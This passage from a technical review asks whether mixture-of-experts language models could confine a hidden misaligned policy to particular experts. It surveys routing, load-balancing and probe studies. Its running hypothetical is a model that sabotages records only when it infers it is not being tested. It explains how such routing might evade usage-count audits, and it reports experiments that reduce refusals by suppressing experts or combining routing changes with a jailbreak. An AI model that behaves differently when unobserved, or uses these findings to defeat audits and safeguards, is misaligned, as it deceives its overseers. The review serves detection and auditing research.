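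The claim about whole experts is based on descriptions of experts in three models and on a further measurement. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, this difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase is automatic, because splitting a cluster can only add to the measured difference. But the increase was large enough to suggest that experts make finer distinctions than "biology" or "law".

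Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts had some coherence, but that each served many unrelated purposes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, each of which ideally has one meaning. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and sorted those features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. The average was 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

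They suggest that one expert can handle unrelated features with little interference because those features rarely occur together. If they are right, an expert that already does ordinary work could easily also handle the rare context that triggers a hidden policy. Training should then tend to localise the policy partially rather than isolate it in an expert of its own.

Some experts receive a large share of the routing weight in almost every subject domain. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice benchmark into nine domains and ranked experts by their average routing weight in each. In each layer they highlighted from OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found a "standing committee" of two to five experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of domains. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received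 70.5% of the total routing weight.

The method may exaggerate the effect. By default it measures routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts on any subject often end with "Answer:", so similar routing at that point would be expected. When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. But they did not compare this with switching off other experts of similar usage, so part of the drop could come from removing any heavily weighted expert.

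### Routes through several layers

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue for studying the path a token takes through the experts rather than any single expert. They tracked 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, marked a type in Python code or separated hours from minutes.

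They then ran about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers. The groups made sense to a human reader. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings, and another contained brand names from several industries.

However, routes are bound to look more specific than experts. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion routes, so two tokens that share a route are probably alike in many ways. The result still matters for finding a hidden policy, because a trigger context might have its own rare route made up entirely of experts that run constantly during tests. Usage counts for individual experts would not reveal that route, but ordinary training would keep changing all of those experts.

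Ye and colleagues also worked out which part of a token's vector each router can read. A router with $N$ experts computes $N$ scores, so it responds to at most $N$ independent directions. OLMoE's vectors have 2,048 numbers and its routers have 64 rows, which leaves at least 1,984 directions that have no effect on routing in that layer. The researchers split the vector accordingly:

$$h = h^{\text{visible}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

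In the middle layers of six models, the language of the text and the identity and position of the token were mostly in the blind part of the router's input, which is the part the router ignores. The router responded to something more abstract. The blind part still reaches the selected experts and later layers, and it predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, so information that one router ignores can influence the next router's choice.

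In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether routes affect a model's output or merely reflect what it is already doing. They added a fixed amount to the scores of chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which forced tokens onto a new route without directly altering their vectors. When they sent the colon in a Python type annotation along the route for clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, compared with 2% when they used a random route.

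Topics were much harder to control. A route built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did, but their probability reached only 0.8%, and the text barely changed. Of nine topics, only religion and money showed a strong effect. The forced experts also had routing weights of about 0.96, well above the 0.42 that a top-ranked expert normally has. With the weight at 0.42, religious words were still about three and a half times as likely as without intervention. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

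The format experiment also shows that a brief change in routing can have a lasting effect. Forcing the route for the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits to 60%, because each digit made another more likely. An expert that starts a faulty line of code might not need to run again for the rest of the line.

### How the unit of measurement changes the answer

Many of these results conflict less than they seem to. For example, a medical text and a legal text might each contain 100 tokens, 60 of them common words that go to expert A. The other 40 are specialised words, which go to expert B in the medical text and expert C in the legal one. Ranking experts by usage puts A first in both texts, which suggests a "standing committee" of experts used whatever the subject. If researchers compare only the specialised words, the two texts share no experts, which suggests specialisation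 by subject. The cosine similarity between the full usage counts is 0.69, where 1 would mean identical proportions, and a researcher could cite that figure as evidence for either view.

Expert A may use different neurons for "the" in the two texts, and the word may have passed through different experts in the layer before. So an expert can serve several subjects while the neurons it uses and the route a token takes between experts still depend on the subject.

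Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues disagree even though both studied whole experts in OLMoE, because they measured different things. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what makes the router select it. An expert could run on dozens of unrelated kinds of token and contribute strongly to only one, so selection is the stricter standard for exclusive isolation.

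OpenMoE's result is a real exception. Its developers measured how routers assign individual tokens to experts, as later researchers did with "apple" and "bank", but found the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the models differ.

### Whether a router could read "I am not being tested"

Suppose the coding model corrupts records only when it infers that nobody is testing it. No particular word or subject marks that situation, so the router would have to respond to an inference that earlier layers had computed from scattered evidence.

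Researchers have had some success at reading such conclusions with linear probes. A probe is a direction $v$ in the space of token vectors, and its reading for a token is

$$s = v \cdot h$$

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. They built a probe from the difference between the model's vectors when it answered yes and no to simple questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger misbehaviour from the rest. But the misbehaviour may have been unusually easy to detect because researchers had planted it.

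*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adapted the method for test awareness, using pairs of texts in which the model said it was or wasn't being evaluated. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built similar probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested whether the probes could distinguish real user requests from an honesty benchmark. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe at each model's best layer scored above 0.7.

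But real requests and benchmark questions differ in many ways besides the presence of a test, and a probe might pick up any of them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built probes from 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks to test this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had reported a steady relation between test awareness and model size. Noël found that changing only the wording made the correlation between the two range from +0.94 to −0.82 on the same four models. Even a direction that carried no information about evaluation reproduced a good part of the published scores.

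More recent results are weaker still. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built for studying awareness that a model doesn't voice. The best of ten probes had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks, and directions built from contrasting pairs scored only 0.45 to 0.56. On two of the benchmarks, readings fell close to chance deeper into the model's reasoning. Models seem to carry linear traces of whether a prompt looks like a test, but there is little evidence that those traces amount to a belief about being tested.

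If such a trace exists, nothing in the design of a router prevents it from using it. The router's score for expert $e$ is $g_e = p_e \cdot h$, where $p_e$ is the expert's row in the matrix. That is the same calculation as a probe. If training added $c$ times the probe direction to the row, the new score would be

$$(p_e + c\,v) \cdot h = g_e + c\,s$$

and the expert would become more likely to run whenever the reading $s$ was high. The trace might currently lie in the part of the vector that the router can't read, but that only describes the router as it stands. Further training could turn a row towards it.

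Exclusive isolation would need a much better reading than most of these probes give. Suppose the readings for trigger tokens and for other tokens form two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.7, a cut-off that catches 90% of trigger tokens also lets in about 70% of the others. At 0.99 it lets in about 2%, but if only one token in a thousand comes from the trigger context, about 96% of the tokens reaching the expert would still be ordinary. The router could do better by combining the trace with another feature, such as "this file records what agents do", and training might find a direction that separates the tokens better than the one the researchers found.

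Training would not necessarily make a router use the trace. Developers can deliberately train routers to use abstract features. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) describes tuning routers to select experts that help a model rely on the passage it is given, and the tuned models also did better on kinds of task that they had not trained on. Ordinary training, which does not have this goal, favours routing based on test awareness only if using different experts in tests and in real work reduces the error. Load balancing may also discourage routers from using a feature that every token in a batch shares.

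Routers also seem to respond more to strong signals. Ye and colleagues could predict the top expert 38% to 78% of the time from the 2% of a vector's numbers that were usually largest, but only 1% to 4% of the time from random sets of the same size. A weak signal of test awareness would have to compete with those large numbers to affect routing.

No published experiment appears to have checked whether routers respond to test awareness. Researchers could check this directly by adding the probe direction to a model's vectors, counting how many expert selections change, and comparing that count with the count for random directions of the same length.

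## Whether load balancing leaves room for a rarely used expert

Even if a router can recognise a trigger context, load balancing during training may prevent it from reserving an expert for that context. Developers use load balancing for reasons unrelated to hidden behaviour. Experts usually sit on different chips, so an overloaded expert leaves the other chips idle, and He and colleagues add that experts the router rarely selects end up undertrained.

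### What happens without balancing

A router without load balancing tends to settle on a few experts, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that only those few then receive gradient. The experts start out random, and one of them gets slightly more tokens by chance. It learns from those tokens and becomes more useful than the others, so the router sends it still more, and the neglected experts never catch up.

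Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE with and without load balancing. Without it, every token in the first layer initially went to the same expert. A second expert later began to receive some tokens, but the rest, which the researchers call "dead weights", stayed almost unused. The balanced version predicted text better after only a few billion tokens of training.

An expert that was unused from the start of training is a poor place to hide a policy, because it has never learned anything and weight decay shrinks its weights. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) describes a model of about 60 billion parameters trained by Jin and colleagues. Experts in its lowest layers received so little gradient that weight decay shrank their weights until switching them off barely changed the model. A hidden policy would need an expert that learned something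 and then fell out of use, or one that keeps learning from very few tokens.

### A penalty for uneven use

The older way to balance a layer of $N$ experts is to add a penalty, the auxiliary loss, to the training error:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the layer's selections, which is its usage divided by $k$. $P_i$ is the expert's average softmax weight across the batch, including tokens for which the router doesn't select it. ($P_i$ is a single number, not the router's matrix $P$.) OLMoE's developers multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the training loss.

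The shares $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient, and training treats them as fixed. It can lower the penalty only by changing the scores. For one token in a batch of $T$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial g_j} = \frac{N}{T}\, w_j \Big( f_j - \sum_{i} f_i w_i \Big)$$

where $w_j$ is the token's softmax weight for expert $j$. The sum is the average share of all the experts, weighted by how much this token favours each. Training lowers an expert's score if the expert is busier than that average and raises it if the expert is less busy. An idle expert has $f_j = 0$, so its score always goes up.

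OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so with balanced usage each expert would process 12.5% of tokens. An expert that ran only for a trigger token appearing once in a million tokens would be used 125,000 times less often. These calculations are illustrative and do not come from any published study.

The penalty for this is nevertheless slight. With perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/64 and the loss is exactly 1. If one expert is idle and has no softmax weight, while the other 63 share the work equally, the loss is

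$$64 \times 63 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{63}\right)^2 = \tfrac{64}{63} \approx 1.016$$

After multiplication by 0.01, the penalty for an idle expert adds only 0.00016 to the training error. But if the trigger accounts for one token in a million, a dedicated expert would have to reduce the error on each trigger token by about 160 to offset that penalty. A model with a perplexity of 10 has an average error of only 2.3 per token, so on these numbers training would not favor keeping an expert idle for so rare a trigger.

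However, training follows local gradients and may never reach the better arrangement. The upward push on an idle expert is proportional to $w_j$. If the expert's score on ordinary tokens is 10 below the typical score, both $w_j$ and the push are about 22,000 times smaller than usual. An expert that far behind could stay there for a long time.

The value of the loss can also mislead. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing doesn't give the lowest possible auxiliary loss. Suppose one expert always ranks ninth, almost level with the eight that the router selects, and those nine share all the softmax weight. If the other 63 experts take equal turns in the top eight, the loss is about 0.90, lower than with perfect balance, even though one expert never runs. However, the gradient would soon push that expert into the top eight.

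### A bias for under-used experts

A strong penalty can make the model worse at predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore replaced it with a bias, a number $b_i$ for each expert that starts at zero. If $s_i$ is the expert's score after a function such as the sigmoid has squeezed it between 0 and 1, the router selects the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$. After each batch, the bias changes by a fixed amount $u$, usually 0.001:

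$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \,\operatorname{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert processed and $\bar{c}$ is the average for the layer. The bias affects only which experts run, since the routing weights still come from the original scores $s_i$.

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared the two methods in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. With the penalty, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than its even share of tokens in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger. With the bias, the excess was 4% in both models, and perplexity was slightly lower. But a low excess does not rule out an idle expert. If one of 64 experts never ran and the others split its work evenly, the busiest would exceed its even share by only 1.6%.

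The update rule is better evidence against idle experts. As long as an expert gets less than its share, its bias rises at every step. Hernanz notes that, with scores between 0 and 1, an expert whose bias is 1 higher than a rival's ranks ahead of that rival for every token. If the bias rises by 0.001 per step, an idle expert would gain that lead over a rival with an unchanging bias in at most 1,000 steps, and ordinary tokens would start to reach it well before then. Hernanz also cites a proof by Han and Zhong that, in the simpler case where the router's scores never change, the bias brings every expert to within $N - 1$ tokens of its even share if the steps are small enough. In Hernanz's models, which have 32 experts per layer and an even share of 8,192 tokens per step, that would be a shortfall of at most 31 tokens.

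In practice, the scores change, and the bias can lag behind. According to Hernanz, the busiest expert in the first expert layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra received about 12 times its share after 12 trillion training tokens, although the model used both a bias and a penalty. In the median layer, the figure stayed near 1.2 times. Most of the failures that Hernanz lists were in the lowest layers, where vectors still mostly reflect the word itself. A router there would have little chance of detecting a situation such as an unsupervised job.

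The bias can raise an expert's usage without raising its routing weight. Suppose an expert scores 0.01 on ordinary tokens and 0.9 on trigger tokens, while the seven experts selected with it score 0.5 each. If the layer scales the weights to sum to 1, the expert's weight is 0.3% on ordinary tokens and 20% on trigger tokens. The bias could raise its usage to 12.5% while it still contributed almost nothing outside the trigger context. An auditor could detect this by adding up routing weights, but not by counting selections. Training would tend to make the expert contribute more on ordinary tokens, because it would also learn from them and the router would raise its score wherever it became useful.

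Both methods make exclusive isolation, where an expert serves only the misaligned policy, less likely, and the bias does so more reliably than the penalty. Neither prevents partial localisation, where the expert also does ordinary work, because balancing depends only on how many tokens each expert receives. An expert with a usage of 12.5% could do ordinary work on 124,999 of every 125,000 tokens it processes and carry out the misaligned policy on the remaining one. Balancing would not push the router to send that trigger token to a different expert.

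### Balance within a text or across a batch

How strictly load balancing rules out specialised experts depends on which tokens the developers count together. A large training run splits each batch across many chips, and each chip processes a few texts at a time, often on the same subject. Most open-source training software computed the balancing penalty separately for each chip's texts, so even a chip that had only computer code had to spread it over all the experts.

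Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested the effect of pooling counts of expert use across chips. They trained models of three sizes, varying only the number of texts in each pooled count. Perplexity fell at all three sizes when the counts covered more texts.

| Model and training data | Balancing method | Perplexity, small groups | Perplexity, pooled counts |
|---|---|---|---|
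| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | Penalty | 8.167 (4 texts) | 8.038 (512 texts) |
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | Bias | 8.521 (4 texts) | 8.080 (512 texts) |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | Penalty | 5.778 (16 texts) | 5.603 (512 texts) |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | Penalty | 5.862 (8 texts) | 5.779 (128 texts, plus a running count) |

Pooling helped because it brought in more varied texts, not because larger samples give steadier counts. The researchers tested this by balancing on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a small group. Perplexity in the first setting was 8.041, almost as good as with full pooling.

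Pooling also made experts more specialised. With small groups, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and most experts were used about equally often on English literature. With pooled counts, many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts with one another but hardly any with code. Qiu and colleagues measured only how often experts ran, and only in pre-training, so their results don't show what the experts did or whether the pattern survives later training.

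An expert can be idle in most texts if load is balanced across a pool of texts rather than within each one. With 1,000 texts of equal length, an expert whose even share is 12.5% of the tokens could process every token in 125 texts and none in the other 875, whereas balancing each text separately would make it process an eighth of the tokens in every text. A developer who tested the model only on texts like those 875 would never run the expert, even though its total usage in training was perfectly balanced.

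OLMoE shows some unevenness of this kind. Muennighoff and colleagues measured its auxiliary loss on different kinds of text, using a version of the formula in which even routing gives 8. The loss was 9.09 on web pages and 13.85 on code from GitHub.

But the expert must still receive its share of tokens across the batch. That share is 1.6% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an expert could serve a single subject that made up 1.6% of the training text. Requests to edit the software that records what AI agents do are surely much rarer than that, so the expert would also have to handle other material. This again suggests partial localisation.

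Some developers add a weak penalty for imbalance within each text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines a bias with such a penalty. Its developers set the penalty's coefficient to 0.0005, which they call relatively high, to keep the experts balanced on data unlike the pre-training mix. This should also make it harder for an expert to go unused through whole texts. Qiu and colleagues found that a small-group penalty with 1% of the main penalty's weight raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795 in the 43-billion-parameter model.

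### Features that every token shares

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation for why small groups discourage specialisation. Their Proposition 2 divides each token's vector into a part $\mu$ that every token in the batch shares and a part $\xi_i$ that averages out to zero:

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

They use a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average softmax weights and perfectly equal ones. When scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, so the $\xi_i$ terms cancel in the average. What remains is

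$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \left\| P\mu - \overline{P\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

where $\overline{P\mu}$ is the average of the scores that $\mu$ produces and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The penalty disappears when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. It then can't affect which experts have the highest scores, so the router ignores whatever all the tokens have in common.

Balancing load within a single text discourages the router from choosing experts based on features that the text's tokens might share, such as a subject or signs that the text comes from a test. Few such features are common to all of the thousands of texts in a pooled batch, so balancing across the batch restricts the router less.

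The same algebra applies to a rare trigger that adds a vector $\tau$ to every token in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of texts, assuming the tokens share nothing else. If counts are pooled across texts, the average token contains $\varepsilon\tau$, so the penalty for routing on the trigger is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If each text is balanced separately, the full $\tau$ appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the texts, so the average penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For a trigger in one text out of 1,000, separate balancing penalises this routing 1,000 times as much as pooled balancing does.

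The proposition assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. Real routers are also trained to help predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect them to give less weight to shared features without ignoring them. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which used the penalty, but not in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which used a bias.

That comparison is hard to interpret because the second pair was also trained with a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The first pair used AdamW and the second used Muon. In experiments on small models, Hernanz found that training the rest of the network with Muon made the vectors reaching the first router much more alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, versus 0.07 with AdamW. The difference between the two pairs could come from the optimizer, the balancing method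 or both.

### How routers and experts shape each other

When the router sends a token to an expert, training updates both the expert and the router's row for that expert. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that the gradients for that row and for the expert's input weights are both multiples of the token's vector $h$. The row and the expert therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens.

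They tested this coupling in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In all three, experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router had scored highly for them. They then removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, leaving the selection and weights unchanged. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did.

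Coupling between the router and an expert could help keep trigger tokens going to the same expert. If sending them there reduces the error, training on each one makes the expert respond more strongly to similar tokens and makes the router more likely to send them there. But in a balanced expert, only one in every 125,000 tokens is a trigger token, and the other 124,999 shape the same weights.

The auxiliary loss weakens the coupling because it adjusts every row of the router for every token, whichever experts run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the auxiliary loss and one with a bias. At three layers, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the auxiliary loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias. So although the bias limits idle experts more strictly, it may leave routers better able to distinguish contexts.

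The same researchers built a router with no trained weights, which sends each token to the experts whose past tokens it most resembles on average. Perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, so this averaging accounts for much of what an ordinary router learns. The extra error was concentrated on rare words and disappeared for the most common ones. Ordinary routers therefore seem to learn something about rare cases that averaging misses, and a router would need this to send a rare trigger to a particular expert.

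Load balancing can also spread a behaviour across several experts. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pseudo-Balancing to True Specialization*, argue that it can send the same input to different experts at different stages of training, so that several experts learn some of the same things. OLMoE's routing was only partly stable during pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues report that up to about 60% of expert selections already matched those of the finished model after 1% of pre-training, and up to about 80% did after 40%. A behaviour learned early would have had more chance to spread than one learned late.

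### Whether balancing continues after pre-training

Hernanz lists the balancing methods in recent open models:

| Model | Bias | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, calculated from the previous batch's scores | None listed |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Yes | None listed |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | None listed | Yes |

Balancing often weakens before training ends. DeepSeek-V3's developers stopped updating its biases for the last 500 billion tokens of pre-training. The Beam developers gradually reduced the update rate to zero because they thought late updates might respond too strongly to unusual batches. Once the biases stop changing, they no longer rise to send more tokens to an expert that the router starts using less. A policy learned late would therefore face less pressure from balancing.

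Muennighoff and colleagues turned off OLMoE's load-balancing penalty during fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, the model's average benchmark score was 54.0 without the penalty and 52.8 with it. After preference tuning, the scores were 57.7 and 57.1, respectively. Routing hardly changed, with the auxiliary loss going from 12.22 to 12.16 on the instruction data, although it rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on GitHub code. They fine-tuned on a broad mixture of tasks, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer trained on one narrow kind of example without balancing.

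Reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks, can disturb routing much more. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two runs of a model with 384 experts per layer, 8 of which run per token. In the run where the router could change, the share of one layer's experts that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% (about 2 experts) to 22% (about 84) within 20 steps. Putting the original router back restored the balance and left benchmark scores unchanged, so the router had drifted but the experts still worked.

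Unlike the dead experts in OLMoE's unbalanced run, these experts had learned something in pre-training that could be preserved. But an expert just under the threshold still processed about 6 million tokens per training step, since a tenth of the even share is 0.2% of tokens and each step used about 3 billion. The report doesn't give the number of experts that received no tokens.

Xiaomi's solution was to freeze the router during reinforcement learning, which kept the share of neglected experts near 1%. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends freezing only as a last resort, because in its tests freezing limited what the model could learn. It suggests trying a different training algorithm first, then adding noise or an auxiliary loss. Training can't give an expert a new role by changing a frozen router, but expert selection can still drift, as it did in the *SEUF* experiments.

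Xiaomi also uses routing replay. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes this as recording which experts ran while the model attempted a task and reusing them to compute the update. *PR2* (2026) warns that this may prevent gradients from reaching experts that an updated router would have selected. An expert that never runs during the practice tasks would then receive no gradient from them, even if the updated router would select it.

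## How far refusal is confined to particular experts

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on identity theft. Researchers have studied refusal more than any other behaviour that a model shows only in certain contexts, so it is a useful test case for a hidden policy.

Refusal is an imperfect stand-in for a hidden misaligned policy. Developers train refusal openly, on many examples covering many subjects, and models refuse often. Researchers can produce a refusal by typing a harmful request, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden policy doesn't know what context triggers it. A refusal is also often just a stock sentence, so a small disturbance at the start of the answer may prevent it. A policy that has to steer a long coding job might be harder to disrupt that way.

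### Switching off the experts linked to refusal

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that refusal depends on a few experts. It compared which experts four models used most on plain harmful requests, jailbroken versions of those requests, and harmless requests, then switched off a few experts that seemed to control refusal.

| Model | Experts switched off | Share of routed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after |
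|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The paper's headline figure for Qwen3, a 22% drop in refusals, is in percentage points and amounts to about a quarter of the model's refusals. That is still a large effect for 12 experts out of 6,144, and the choice of experts mattered. Lai and colleagues also tried 15 experts picked without checking that the choice held up across repeated samples of prompts, and refusals fell by only 7 points.

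However, these experts are also used for many ordinary requests. The selection didn't exclude experts that were often active on harmless requests, and the researchers found that routing on harmless requests resembled routing on harmful ones. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang et al., 2026) later applied the SAFEx ablation to six models and tested them on 228 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. Average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 50.1%, where guessing would give about 25%. A later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped from 83.3% to 54.8%. Some of the lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage, since a model that is worse at interpreting requests is less likely to refuse harmful ones.

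In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) compared expert usage in refusals with usage in harmful answers to the same questions, then changed how readily the routers chose the experts that differed most. The effect varied widely between models. On 100 malicious instructions, adjusting the routers to favor harmful answers cut the share of safe answers from 66% to 25% in Mixtral, but only from 100% to 84% in gpt-oss-120b and from 100% to 99% in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Adjusting Mixtral's routers to favor refusals raised its share to 80%. The models still wrote fluently, though fluency is a much easier test than academic questions.

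On 50 harmful requests, a known jailbreak prompt alone left all of gpt-oss-120b's answers safe, and changing the model's routing alone left 90% safe. Combining the two left none safe. Experts that seem almost unnecessary for safe answers under ordinary prompts can therefore be decisive under a jailbreak prompt.

A much smaller study found a weaker effect in Mixtral. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, suppressed two sets of five experts in separate runs and gave the model 100 harmful prompts each time. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 with the first set and from 34 to 22 with the second. But the unmodified model's count differed by 10 between the two runs, about as much as suppression changed it. With the first set, 18 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 8 went the other way. If suppression had no effect, a split at least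 that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The second set's split was 15 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

Siddiky chose experts that scored higher on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. If refusal depended on experts reserved for harmful requests, suppressing the ones Siddiky chose should have had little effect.

### Whether refusing changes the route

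If certain experts handled only refusal, a model's routing should differ visibly when it refuses. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and comparing the routing on the two replies. As a control, they compared the routing on refusals of two different requests.

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the router's probabilities for expert $i$ in the two cases, and $m_i$ is their average, the divergence is

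$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The measure is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they share no experts. The researchers averaged it over tokens and layers. They also counted how many of the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer were the same.

| | Refusal and compliance, same request | Refusals of different requests |
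|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b: divergence | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| gpt-oss-20b: shared top experts | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B: divergence | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B: shared top experts | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite: divergence | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite: shared top experts | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 |

The subject of the request affected the routing far more than whether the model refused. In a second experiment, adding a prefix meant to make the model refuse also had little effect, changing the routing by 0.01 on coding requests and 0.03 on translation requests, while the two tasks differed from each other by 0.41. But this experiment measured routing only on the request, so it couldn't detect a change that began with the reply.

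Intent had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on roughly the same subject. For example, a request about stealing an identity became one about getting a legal identity. The average divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs of requests. Changing the intent therefore made at most about 40% as much difference as changing the subject usually does. The true figure is probably lower because some rewrites also changed the subject, as when a request about breaking up a marriage became one about courting someone.

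The averages could also miss a small group of refusal experts. If one of Qwen3's 48 layers switched to a completely different set of experts, the average divergence would rise by only 1/48, or about 0.02. The measured difference between refusing and complying was 0.014, so there could have been a large change in one layer, and certainly a change in a few experts. Counting the top eight could miss refusal experts too, because it ranks experts by their total weight over the whole reply and would leave out an expert that ran only on the first few words. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues say that their results don't exclude experts associated with a behaviour.

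This is how Fayyaz and colleagues could find experts whose use differed between refusals and harmful answers while the overall routing hardly changed. Siddiky's counts for Mixtral are consistent with this. Of its 256 experts, 216 were used about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, 22 were used more on harmless prompts and 18 more on harmful ones. The exact split means little, because the counts come from only 20 prompts and Siddiky chose the cut-off by inspecting the data.

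Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones to find "safety experts" can also mislead, because the prompts differ in subject matter. In Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the harmful requests differed from the coding requests by 0.52 and from the translation requests by 0.71. An expert that ran more on the harmful set might be responding to talk of weapons or fraud, in which case it would run just as much on a news report about them.

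### Refusal outside the experts

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Marbut, Wheeler and Olson tested whether experts picked by routing statistics carry the signal that controls refusal. They built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in dense models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and that counteracting this direction mostly stops the model from refusing. Marbut and colleagues found such directions in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, then measured how much of the effect they could reproduce with a direction taken from one expert's output.

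On average, a single expert reproduced 78% of the effect when the researchers searched across layers, and 54% when they used the layer and token position that had worked best for the full residual stream.

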